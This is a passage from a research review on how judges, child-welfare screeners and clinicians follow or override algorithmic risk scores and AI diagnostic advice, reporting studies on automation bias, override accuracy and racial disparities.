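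Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also report that judges gave Black defendants longer sentences relative to the algorithm's advice, while departures linked to age, employment and marital status were lenient. They suggest bias against an out-group as a possible cause. The racial difference may also reflect facts that are correlated with race but missing from the data, though race itself, unlike youth, cannot justify a different sentence. Judges who override a score can therefore add group bias to a decision as well as remove it.

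Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had followed every recommendation to divert someone from prison. Fewer people would have gone to prison and sentences would have been shorter, but reoffending would have risen slightly. Judges actually used the scores less over time, which matches the fading effect in Kentucky. If experience with a tool made judges dependent on it, they would have used the scores more.

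### Telling good overrides from bad ones

Judges may override a tool because they want to release more people than it recommends, or because they think its recommendation is wrong for a particular defendant. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) separates these reasons by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. The study covers a large mid-Atlantic city that was among the first places in the United States to adopt a pretrial tool.

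Suppose a judge releases 700 of 1,000 defendants, and 126 of those released miss court or are rearrested. If the algorithm had released the 700 defendants with the lowest risk scores, perhaps only 109 would have missed court or been rearrested. Since both released the same number of people, the 17 extra failures come from the judge's worse choice of whom to release, not from a more lenient policy.

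The 109 is hard to estimate because the judge jailed some of the people whom the algorithm would have released. Angelova and colleagues made use of the court's practice of assigning cases to judges more or less at random. Some judges released almost everyone below a given score, so the conduct of those defendants gives a good estimate of how the whole group would behave. The researchers extrapolated from the more lenient judges to the few people whom even those judges had jailed.

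In the study, 90% of the 62 judges did worse than the algorithm. Nearly 70% made overrides no better than random ones. On average, the judges' discretion raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, but they were only about six people, too few to support firm conclusions about what makes a judge good at overriding it.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They seem to have made better use of information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more importance to mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicted little, and too little to aggravating circumstances, which predicted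 more.

The judges who did worse than the algorithm were also more easily swayed by unrelated events. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they became much more likely to jail other defendants who looked low-risk. The judges who beat the algorithm were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement, though the two groups had similar politics and years of experience. In an earlier draft, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022) reported that the weaker judges also widened racial disparities among defendants with the same potential for misconduct, while the better judges generally narrowed them.

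These results don't necessarily contradict those from Dane County, where the judge made fewer errors than the tool, because the two comparisons test different things. Angelova and colleagues hold the number of people released fixed, so they test only how well the judge and the algorithm rank defendants by risk. The Dane County researchers compared decisions at the tool's own cutoff, so the tool did worse if that cutoff led it to recommend cash bail too often. A court could therefore have a tool that ranks defendants better than its judges do but still recommends detention too often. The two studies also covered different tools and courts.

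### Release recommendations in New York City

New York City's tool predicts only whether a defendant will return to court. State law requires bail decisions to serve the purpose of securing that return and does not allow judges to detain people as a danger to the public. Goh, Rempel and Weill (2025), in *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment*, compared judges' decisions at 251,917 first court appearances from 2021 to 2023 with the tool's recommendations on releasing defendants without payment or supervision.

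| Most serious charge | Tool recommended release | Judges granted release, all cases | Judges granted release when the tool recommended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent felony | 79% | 25% | 30% |
| Nonviolent felony | 77% | 42% | 51% |
| Misdemeanour | 92% | 78% | 83% |

A validation study found that 90% of people who were recommended for release and then released attended every court date. A violent charge did not make people less likely to attend. Judges probably gave the charge weight for other reasons, such as fear that the defendant would hurt someone, despite the limits in the law. The statute is not entirely clear, because it requires judges to consider some factors that may have no connection with attendance.

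Judges also gave extra weight to criminal history and unstable housing, which the tool had already taken into account. This matters for racial equality. The tool recommended release for similar shares of Black, Hispanic and white defendants (87%, 88% and 85%). But in violent felony cases where it recommended release, judges granted it to 26% of Black, 32% of Hispanic and 43% of white defendants. After Goh and colleagues controlled for other factors, the gap between Black and white defendants fell from 17 percentage points to 9.

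In nonviolent felony cases, judges in the Bronx followed 72% of release recommendations, compared with 39–43% in Manhattan, Queens and Staten Island.

These figures measure how often judges departed from the tool, not how much it influenced them. New York had no comparison group, and Goh and colleagues could not tell whether judges had considered the recommendations. The 83% agreement on misdemeanours may mean only that judges release most people facing minor charges. The tool may still have affected decisions on violent felonies, where agreement was 30%, since judges might have released even fewer people without it.

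### Lay people with the same kind of score

*Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance* (2019), a laboratory study by Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, found that participants changed 7% of their predictions. That is close to the shift in Dane County, although the Dane County figure measures a difference in agreement between two groups of cases.

*Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) compared people who saw a risk score with people who did not. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, those who saw the score predicted more accurately but still did much worse than the algorithm alone. False alarms fell for both Black and white defendants, but for high-risk defendants the score affected the two groups unequally.

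In a 2021 experiment with 2,140 lay participants, Green and Chen measured people's estimates of risk separately from their decisions about whether to release a defendant. They found that seeing a score also made participants' decisions more sensitive to increases in the risk they perceived, and racial disparity in detention grew slightly, by 1.9%. People could easily miss such a change in themselves because they would still feel that they were making their own decisions. Override rates would not reveal it either, since someone can reject a particular score and still care more about risk after seeing it.

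Judges may be less susceptible than lay participants because they weigh risk against other aims every day and have their own habits for doing so. They also hear from lawyers and face the consequences of their decisions, while lay participants see tidy summaries.

### Wisconsin's required warnings

A Wisconsin trial judge referred to a high score from COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment tool, when sentencing Eric Loomis to six years in prison. Loomis argued that this was unfair because the company kept its formula secret, so he could not challenge the score. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but ruled that a risk score must not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long.

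The Wisconsin Supreme Court also required a written warning in any presentence report that contains a COMPAS score. The warning must state that the formula is secret, that the tool compares defendants with a national sample, and that some studies have raised questions about whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk. It must also state that such tools need regular monitoring and updating, and that COMPAS's developers did not design it for sentencing.

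These warnings address the apparent objectivity of a score by describing the human choices and possible errors behind it. Some Wisconsin judges share the court's doubts. One Dane County judge told the Associated Press (2019) that some people treat a risk assessment "like a crystal ball that works". The ruling came a year before the Dane County trial began, so it might have made officials there more sceptical than judges elsewhere, although it concerned a different tool at a different stage of a case.

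But the warnings may not address the most common problem. They could help a judge who trusts a score too much, but would not help the weaker judges in Angelova and colleagues' study, who needed to know which of their own reasons for departing from the score were bad. A general warning about the tool could give such a judge another reason to trust a poor hunch.

### Modest averages and what they hide

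In their review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi rate the effects of risk tools as modest at most and say the evidence does not suggest over-reliance. They consider the declining use of scores in Virginia a reason to worry less about automation bias. The decline is evidence against the simplest version of the critics' fear, that judges defer to a number because a machine produced it.

The effect may be more than modest in some places. The review cites a 2019 meta-analysis of 22 observational studies by Jodi Viljoen and colleagues, in which the tools reduced the odds of incarceration by 37%. If half of all defendants would have been jailed without the tools, a reduction of that size would lower the share to about 39%. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, so the true effect could be much smaller.

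An average can also conceal changes in opposite directions. In Dane County, the judge moved towards both kinds of recommendation, according to the trial's counts, but the share of defendants facing cash bail was almost the same with the tool (25.6%) as without it (25.2%). Imai and colleagues found that the tool had little overall effect on decisions. A second trial, in Utah, had a more lenient tool and harsher judges. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports the decisions in 9,855 cases there, from which the same rates can be calculated.

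| Recommendation | Decisions that matched it when the judge had not seen it | When the judge had seen it |
|---|---|---|
| Dane County: cash bail | 43% | 52% |
| Dane County: signature bond | 85% | 89% |
| Utah: release without cash bail | 20% | 28% |
| Utah: against such release | 85% | 84% |

In Dane County, the tool led judges to demand cash more often when it recommended cash and less often when it did not, and the two changes cancelled out. Some defendants faced a harsher decision because of a tool that was already too harsh under most weightings of its errors. The effect was larger for defendants with a high risk score. Danser and colleagues found that signature bonds fell from 58% to 45% among those who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime. Judges in Utah also moved towards the tool's recommendations. They still rejected most release recommendations after seeing them, but became noticeably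 more lenient.

The average may also hide differences between groups. With the tool, the share of women in Dane County who received a signature bond rose from 79% to 84%, while the share of men fell from 74% to 72%. The tool does not use gender. Imai and colleagues treat this pattern as only suggestive, and their preliminary data included only 400 women.

Judges also differ in how often they follow recommendations. In *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, Anwar, Engberg and colleagues found that 15% of judges followed release recommendations less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed them more than 70% of the time. The most compliant judges released over three times as many defendants as the least compliant, with no difference in reoffending. Where cases are assigned at random, which judge a defendant gets may affect their release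 more than the recommendation does.

Judges may also defer to the tool only when they have no strong opinion. In May 2018, the Dane County commissioner Brian Asmus had to decide whether Eddie Armstrong, who faced several misdemeanour charges and had missed court once before, should pay $300 to leave jail. Prosecutors wanted him to pay, the public defender asked for a signature bond, and the tool's recommendation matched the defender's request. Madison365 reports that Asmus called it "a close call" and said he would "go along with the Public Safety Assessment". Armstrong came to court two months later. In October he missed a morning sentencing hearing and arrived that afternoon, blaming a scheduling mix-up. A judge could follow the tool in every case this close without much changing the court's error rate, because either decision is about as likely to be right, but the recommendation may still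 have decided whether Armstrong had to find $300.

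## Child abuse hotline screening in Allegheny County

Most of the judges in Angelova and colleagues' study did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Call screeners at the child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have a better basis for disagreeing with an algorithm, because they hear what the caller says is happening to a child, whereas the county's risk score depends mainly on old records.

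The county, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. In *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (2026), Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, two of whom helped build the tool, describe it as the first automated risk model to support decisions in child protection. State law requires the county to investigate every report it classes as abuse, so the tool can affect only the other reports, most of which allege neglect.

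### From phone call to investigation

A screener takes the call, looks up the family in the county's records and recommends whether to investigate. The screener then runs the tool to get a score and passes the report to a supervisor, who also sees the score and makes the final decision. If the county investigates, a different worker visits the home without seeing the score. In severe cases, a court may place the child in foster care.

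The first version of the tool predicted two risks for each child, both on a scale from 1 to 20. One was the risk that the child would enter foster care within two years if the county investigated. The other was the risk that someone would report the child again within two years if it did not. The tool used records of earlier reports, criminal justice, public benefits and behavioural health treatment. Staff saw one number, the highest score on either scale for any child in the report.

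A foster care score of 18 or more triggered a "mandatory" investigation, which a supervisor could cancel by documenting a reason. Later versions of the tool predict only foster care placement and replace the number with a notice for the highest-risk reports and some of the lowest-risk ones.

### When the screen showed the wrong score

During the tool's first year and a half, a technical fault made some database queries return zeros in place of real records. Most displayed scores were still close to the correct ones, but some were far off. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the displayed scores with correct ones that the county later recalculated.

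The fault created a natural experiment by showing staff wrong scores for real children, which researchers could not ethically have done. If staff had simply followed the score, families with the same displayed score would have had the same chance of being investigated, whether or not it was correct.

Among children with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the others. When the correct score should have triggered the mandatory flag, staff were about equally likely to investigate however low the displayed score was. The investigators' findings suggest that these were good decisions. Of the cases investigated in the same 11–15 range, they accepted more than half of those with understated scores for services, compared with 15% of the others.

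Staff were less successful at catching scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all cases that displayed a mandatory flag and 57% of those flagged by mistake. Lower down the scale, an overstated score made little difference to how staff treated a case. Some of the 57% probably deserved an investigation anyway, since many wrongly flagged families may have had correct scores just below the cutoff.

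Staff took the tool into account. They investigated about 45% of cases both before and after its introduction, but the rate for cases whose correct score warranted a mandatory flag rose from 58% to 71%.

Because the fault erased records, its errors were not random. A family with an understated score probably had a long history that a screener could read in the file. Screeners may never have noticed that the score was wrong. Reading the file protects a family against a calculation error, but much less against a skewed file. If teachers and neighbours report Black families more readily than white ones, a screener who checks the score against the file will find that the two agree.

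### The tool's racial gap and the workers'

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, compared the staff's decisions with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child with a score of 15 or more. They found a gap of 20 percentage points between Black and white children under that policy and 9 points in the staff's decisions. The county then sent the researchers better data, and the corrected figures below come from Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*.

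| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The hypothetical policy would also have investigated more children than the workers did, about 59% compared with 47%, which could widen the gap by itself. But a stricter policy of investigating only children with mandatory flags would have covered about 27% of children and still produced a gap of 11.7 points, also larger than the workers' gap.

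Cheng and colleagues describe this as workers reducing the algorithm's disparity. The corrected figures suggest, more modestly, that workers did not adopt the tool's larger gap, since their own gap hardly changed when the tool arrived. Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, contrasts such findings with evidence from bail decisions, where overrides may widen racial gaps.

In July 2021, Cheng and colleagues observed and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors. Nine of the 13 said that the tool scored families too high if they had a lot of contact with public agencies and too low if they had little. County records show when a poor family uses public clinics, but not when a family pays for private therapy. One screener saw a score of 20 for a family whose child was already in custody, and wanted to close the report because a home visit would achieve nothing.

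Black families have more contact with these agencies on average, so a worker who discounts such records will narrow the racial gap without considering race. One supervisor said the smaller gap was "not the intention, just the outcome". Five screeners did consider racial bias in who gets reported. One called the tool "very biased, but so is the world", which does not suggest that the staff trusted it because it appeared objective.

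These explanations may partly be hindsight. The interviews took place three years after the decisions in the data, and the researchers showed staff the racial statistics before asking about fairness. The county also disputes that using public services always raises a score. It says receiving benefits was associated with a lower score for 45% of families.

### How following the tool could also narrow the gap

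Rittenhouse and colleagues object that Cheng and colleagues' comparison is purely theoretical, because nobody designed the tool to work without people. They compared decisions on almost 80,000 reports from before and after the tool was introduced. The racial gap, which had been 10.9 points, fell by 3.3. The largest fall, 6 points, was among high-scoring reports, where the default is to investigate. This suggests that staff narrowed the gap partly by following the tool.

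Both findings can be true. Suppose 40 of every 100 Black children and 20 of every 100 white children in a county's reports have high scores. Before the tool is introduced, workers investigate 75% of the high-scoring Black children, 60% of the high-scoring white children and 30% of everyone else. A default then raises the investigation rate for high-scoring children to 80% in both groups.

| Policy | Black children investigated, per 100 | White children investigated, per 100 | Gap |
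|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 48 | 36 | 12 |
| Workers with the default | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Investigate high scores only | 40 | 20 | 20 |

The default narrows the racial gap by making workers treat high-scoring children alike. Leaving every decision to the tool would widen the gap, because more Black children have high scores.

The improvement may not have lasted countywide. In Rittenhouse and colleagues' yearly estimates, the overall gap dropped sharply when the county introduced the tool and then rebounded, although the reduction among high-scoring reports persisted.

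### Whether smaller gaps meant better decisions

Cheng and colleagues first reported that the tool alone would have been 51.0% accurate, compared with 46.5% for workers using it. In the corrected data, the figures were 48.4% for the tool and 50.4% for the workers, and Stapleton and colleagues no longer claim that either is more accurate.

Their measure is also weak. They counted an investigation as correct if the child entered foster care within two years or someone reported the child again within two months. But an investigation can itself lead to foster care, so the decision can help produce the outcome used to judge it. The tool also forecasts foster care, while workers want to know whether a child needs help now, which such a forecast indicates only indirectly.

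Rittenhouse and colleagues found that both kinds of error became less common after the county began using the tool. They counted a case as missed when the county closed a report and a child in it entered foster care within six months. Missed cases fell from 1.50% to 1.17% of reports about white children and from 3.02% to 2.70% of reports about Black children. Investigations that confirmed no allegation fell from 21.7% to 17.8% of reports about white children and from 24.8% to 20.2% of reports about Black children.

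The fall in missed cases may have had little to do with the tool. Rittenhouse and colleagues' figures imply that for abuse reports, which the tool could not affect, entries into foster care within six months fell by about a quarter for white children and a fifth for Black children. Foster care was apparently becoming rarer anyway, although the abuse data begin only in 2015. The fall in unconfirmed investigations is better evidence of improvement, because the unconfirmed share of abuse investigations rose over the same period.

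Rittenhouse and colleagues caution that smaller disparities can reflect decisions that are more consistent but no more accurate. For example, a county could close its racial gap by investigating more white children who don't need a visit.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a randomised trial in a large Colorado county, which avoided the problems of before-and-after comparisons. The trial covered 4,681 children from November 2020 to March 2022. The tool, developed by a team that included Vaithianathan, predicted placement in foster care within two years and gave scores from 1 to 20. It used family history but not the current allegation, and workers knew this.

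Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning, heard the new report read aloud and then looked up the score. For a randomly chosen group of households, the screen showed no score. Unlike Allegheny's tool, this tool had no mandatory flag or default, and nobody had to consult it. The teams wrote down the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see one.

Grimon and Mills measured harm with hospital records, which don't depend on the agency's decisions. Hospital admissions involving injuries were 21% lower among children whose teams could see the score, a result just short of the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.068). An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower for these children (*p* = 0.046), and all six kinds were less common. They had chosen the six kinds in advance but had not specified how to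 combine them, so the evidence of benefit is encouraging but not conclusive.

The teams did not achieve this by investigating high scorers. They investigated about 30% of reports with or without the tool, and in both groups a high score made an investigation hardly more likely than a low one. Many high-scoring families had recently been investigated, and the law often required teams to decide based on the current allegation. An earlier draft reported that the tool slightly shifted investigations away from high scorers, but only because it included 544 children whose teams never consulted the tool.

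Seeing the score changed which children the teams chose at a given level of risk. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had seen the score, and 6% when it had not. Siblings, custody and recent changes also came up more often in notes from meetings where the team saw the score. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score quickly summarized the family's past, which left workers more attention for the new allegation. They can't rule out that seeing any number on the screen would have led the teams to consider family history.

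As with Kentucky's judges, low agreement with the tool hid a real influence, in this case probably a good one.

The results on race are much less certain. Without the tool, Black children with below-median scores were 60 percentage points more likely to face an investigation than other children with similar scores, while with it the two groups' rates were similar. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups in this comparison had as few as 23. Gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income shrank by half or more, but none of these changes was statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant joint result because of a software error.

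Grimon and Mills also simulated a policy of investigating the 30% of children with the highest scores. It would have sent investigators to more Hispanic and low-income families than the workers did, with no sign of a greater reduction in harm for those children.

### What screeners need to correct a score

De-Arteaga and colleagues think Allegheny's staff could correct the faulty scores because they had the call, the original records and time to read them. The staff had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed and had the authority to override it. The researchers could not vary these conditions, so nobody knows how much each contributed.

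Screeners most need independent information. Suppose 20% of a tool's flags are wrong, so the odds that a given flag is wrong are 1 to 4. An override improves accuracy only if the flag is more likely wrong than right, so the screener needs a fact that is more than four times as likely to turn up when the flag is wrong as when it is right. News that the child is already in custody could easily meet that standard, but a parent's clean criminal record could not if the tool had already lowered the score for it.

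A county can lose these conditions without changing the tool. Screeners hired after the tool was introduced may never learn to judge a case from the raw records, and a heavier caseload would leave less time to open them. De-Arteaga and colleagues are unsure whether showing screeners the tool's inputs would help. They might have spotted the false zeros, or they might have trusted the display and stopped checking the records.

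## Clinicians and biased diagnostic models

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), the computer scientist Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether showing clinicians how a biased model works protects them from its errors, and found little sign that it does. Medical regulators have been more hopeful than De-Arteaga and colleagues that such explanations will help users catch a tool's errors. The US Food and Drug Administration has called on developers to make a model's logic visible so that clinicians can review it.

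### A model that diagnosed pneumonia from age

Jabbour and colleagues recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each clinician worked through nine online cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each case included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For every patient, the clinicians judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was present. According to The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, the first two cases came without a model's predictions, the next six came with them, and the last came with advice from an imaginary colleague.

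Some predictions came from a reasonably accurate model and others from models that the researchers had trained to be biased. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia if the patient was 80 or older. The researchers randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see only the predictions and 226 to also see a heat map marking the parts of the X-ray that the model had relied on.

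| Model | Change in accuracy, predictions only | Change in accuracy, predictions with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are measured from a baseline accuracy of 73% without a model, so accuracy fell to about 62% with the biased model and no heat map. Most of the loss was in specificity, the share of patients without a condition whom clinicians correctly clear of it. The biased predictions mainly led clinicians to diagnose diseases that patients did not have.

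A real model might work well for most patients but be biased for one group. If the table's figures held in a hospital, showing clinicians predictions without heat maps would lower overall accuracy only if that group made up more than about a fifth of patients (2.9/14.2). If the group made up 15%, a hospital that tracked only overall accuracy would record a gain of almost one percentage point, even though the group's own diagnoses became much less accurate.

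### Why the heat maps did not help

The heat maps for the biased models were designed to make the bias easy to notice. One published by Michigan Engineering highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as bone density. The patient did not have pneumonia, but some clinicians still diagnosed it. Jabbour expected participants to notice that the model was wrong and stop relying on it. But the heat maps recovered only about two of the 11 lost points, a difference that was not statistically significant.

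A heat map shows which parts of an image influenced a model's output, but not how. To detect age bias from the map, a clinician has to notice that the highlighted area is bone, realise that thin bone is a sign of age, and infer that the output is based on age. Few participants were prepared to look for this. Healthcare Dive reports that nearly 67% did not know that models could be systematically biased.

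Heat maps may add little even when the model is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI's predictions. Adding a heat map raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain.

Like Allegheny's screeners, the clinicians in Jabbour's study had independent evidence, but theirs was weaker. Symptoms, blood tests and an X-ray often leave the cause of respiratory failure uncertain, as the clinicians' baseline accuracy of 73% on yes/no questions suggests. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to an AI's output when it is harder to check. It is reasonable for someone with little confidence in their own reading to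 give weight to a second opinion, but they can't tell which opinions are biased.

### Identical X-ray advice from an AI and a doctor

Jabbour and colleagues did not present the biased predictions as a human colleague's, so their study cannot show whether the machine source mattered. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) compared human and machine sources with 265 physicians in the United States and Canada. Each physician saw eight chest X-rays, each with a short case history and advice on the findings and diagnosis. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but some physicians read that it came from "CHEST-AI", a deep-learning model, and others that it came from an experienced radiologist named Dr. S. Johnson. Both descriptions said the source had a record "on par with experts in the field". The advice was right in six cases and wrong in two.

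The 138 radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower on a seven-point scale when it carried the AI label. The other 127 physicians worked in internal or emergency medicine, where doctors often review X-rays but have less training in reading them. Their ratings did not differ significantly by label.

The label had no significant effect on either group's diagnoses. Wrong advice did a great deal of damage under both labels.

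| Response to the two wrong suggestions | Radiologists | Other physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted both | 27.5% | 41.7% |
| Rejected both | 28.3% | 17.3% |
| Accepted one | 44.2% | 41.0% |

These figures imply that radiologists accepted about 50% of the wrong suggestions and the other physicians about 62%. There may have been more misdiagnoses than this, because Gaube and colleagues marked physicians correct for rejecting a wrong diagnosis, even if the one they proposed instead was also wrong. However, some physicians might have made the same mistakes unaided, and the experiment had no group without advice for comparison.

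The label made no clear difference when both sources had the same record of accuracy, as with citizens in the Dutch school-board experiment. This again favours competence over impartiality as the explanation for label effects. A small label effect is still possible because each physician saw only two pieces of wrong advice and the result for non-radiologists was not far from significance (*p* = 0.081).

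Like Musso's investors, the radiologists followed the AI despite their lower opinion of it. Gaube and colleagues suspect that the timing of the advice mattered more than this opinion. Physicians usually look at a case themselves before consulting a colleague, but in the experiment the advice came with the X-ray and may have led them to look for signs that confirmed it. Wrong advice was especially harmful in two cases where the abnormality was in a known blind spot, such as the area behind the heart.

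### How far experience protects

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared how 27 radiologists with different amounts of experience classified 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

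| Readers | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were right. Experience made a difference only when the suggestions were wrong, and even then the most experienced readers misclassified more than half of the mammograms. These readers had more than 15 years of experience on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the study's publisher. Only five readers were in this group, so their 45.5% accuracy with wrong suggestions is a rough estimate.

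A hospital could easily misread such data if it tested its staff only on cases where the system was right, because novices and veterans would look equally safe.

The drop is too large to use as a prediction of what would happen in a clinic. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the system was simulated, so the study measured how radiologists respond to supposed AI advice, not to a tool in use. A system in use would presumably be wrong less often than 12 times in 40, so it would mislead radiologists less often but also give them fewer chances to become suspicious of it.

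### An instruction or a flag

Jabbour's and Dratsch's participants saw a suggested answer. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) tested whether the wording of the output affects how much harm its bias does. In their study, 438 clinicians and 516 people without clinical expertise read eight summaries of calls to an imaginary crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency. Participants had to send either medical help or the police, with instructions to choose the police only if they thought the man might turn violent.

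The researchers randomly varied whether each summary described the man as white or African American, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim. They also trained a version of GPT-2, an early language model, to recommend calling the police more often for African American and Muslim men, for which about 2,000 short example sentences were enough. Some participants read an instruction, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". Others saw a flag that the model had marked the call "for risk of violence", or no flag if the model would have recommended medical help.

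The table gives odds ratios for calling the police. A value of 1 means the man's race or religion made no difference, and values above 1 mean participants were more likely to call the police on African American or Muslim men.

| Participants and comparison | No AI | Biased instruction | Biased flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians: African American vs white | 0.84 | 1.54 | 1.12 |
| Clinicians: Muslim vs religion not mentioned | 0.85 | 1.49 | 0.79 |
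| Non-experts: African American vs white | 1.10 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Non-experts: Muslim vs religion not mentioned | 0.73 | 1.72 | 0.83 |

Only the four odds ratios for biased instructions differ significantly from 1. At an odds ratio of 1.54, a clinician who would send the police to 30% of white men would send them to about 40% of African American men in the same situations.

The participants showed no significant bias without the AI, so they were not using its output as permission to act on a prejudice they had already shown. Adam and colleagues caution that stating a man's race or religion explicitly may have made participants more careful to avoid bias, and that suggesting it through a name or an accent might have revealed more.

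Participants were supposed to call the police exactly when they expected violence, so the flag gave them almost the same information as the instruction. But with the flag, they had to conclude for themselves whether to call. Similarly, in Kentucky, a recommendation to release defendants changed judges' decisions even though the judges could already see the risk level.

The strongest evidence that wording matters is in how often clinicians followed the model. A biased instruction to call the police multiplied clinicians' odds of calling them by 2.82, about as much as an instruction from an unbiased version of the model (2.74). A biased flag had no detectable effect (0.87). The evidence on racial disparity alone is weaker, because the clinicians' ratios of 1.54 and 1.12 both have wide margins of error and the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

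Flags may protect people from a biased model because people pay less attention to them. Non-experts did not significantly follow flags from either model, so a good model would have helped them little. Clinicians followed the unbiased model's flags to some extent (1.57). Adam and colleagues suggest that clinicians ignored the biased model's flags because it marked an implausible number of calls as dangerous. If so, clinicians could still follow flags from a model with a subtler bias.

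### Physicians and flawed chatbot advice

Today's chatbots produce fluent arguments, not just a label or a heat map. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025, tested how physicians in Pakistan respond when those arguments are wrong. All 44 participants had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

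Physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those who received flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Only half of the cases contained errors, so if performance on the rest was unaffected, scores on the cases with errors must have fallen by about 28 points.

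NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. The flawed advice did harm even though consulting it was optional, which is discouraging for Gaube and colleagues' proposal that hospitals offer AI advice only on request. The physicians were still susceptible after training, but the trial had no untrained group, so it could not test whether the training helped.

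Unlike studies that plant errors in fictitious cases, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a 2026 trial, used real consultations to look for signs that physicians were adopting a chatbot's assessments as their own. The researchers tried to tell from physicians' notes whether the chatbot had assisted with the case, and did hardly better than chance. They also found no significant differences in diagnoses, test orders or treatment plans. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but the chatbot was not set up to mislead physicians, so the trial did not test whether they would have caught a serious error.

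Physicians can also make too little use of a chatbot. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, another 2026 study, cites a randomised experiment in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model did well on its own. The physicians apparently missed much of its good advice.

### Errors that outlast the model

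Hospital staff may keep making a biased model's mistakes after the hospital discovers the bias and switches the model off. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, showed this with students and online recruits, not clinicians. Participants judged whether images of made-up tissue samples contained more dark or more light cells, which indicated whether the patient had an invented disease. A simulated AI misclassified every sample with 40% dark and 60% light cells and classified all the others correctly.

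In an experiment with 199 people, those who used the AI misclassified 35% of these samples, compared with 6% for those who worked alone. After the researchers removed the AI, those who had used it still got 18% wrong, compared with 5% in the other group. When new samples had equal numbers of dark and light cells, they also tended to classify them in the direction of the AI's error. So they had learned a bias, much as Glickman and Sharot's participants did with faces, and extended it to cases the AI had never advised them on.

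Practicing first without the AI did not protect people from its errors. In a further experiment with 197 participants, one group first worked alone and misclassified 7% of the critical samples. Their error rate rose to 37% when they began using the AI. The other group started with the AI, also misclassified 37%, and still misclassified 33% after the AI was removed. About four in five participants said they had noticed mistakes in the AI's recommendations.

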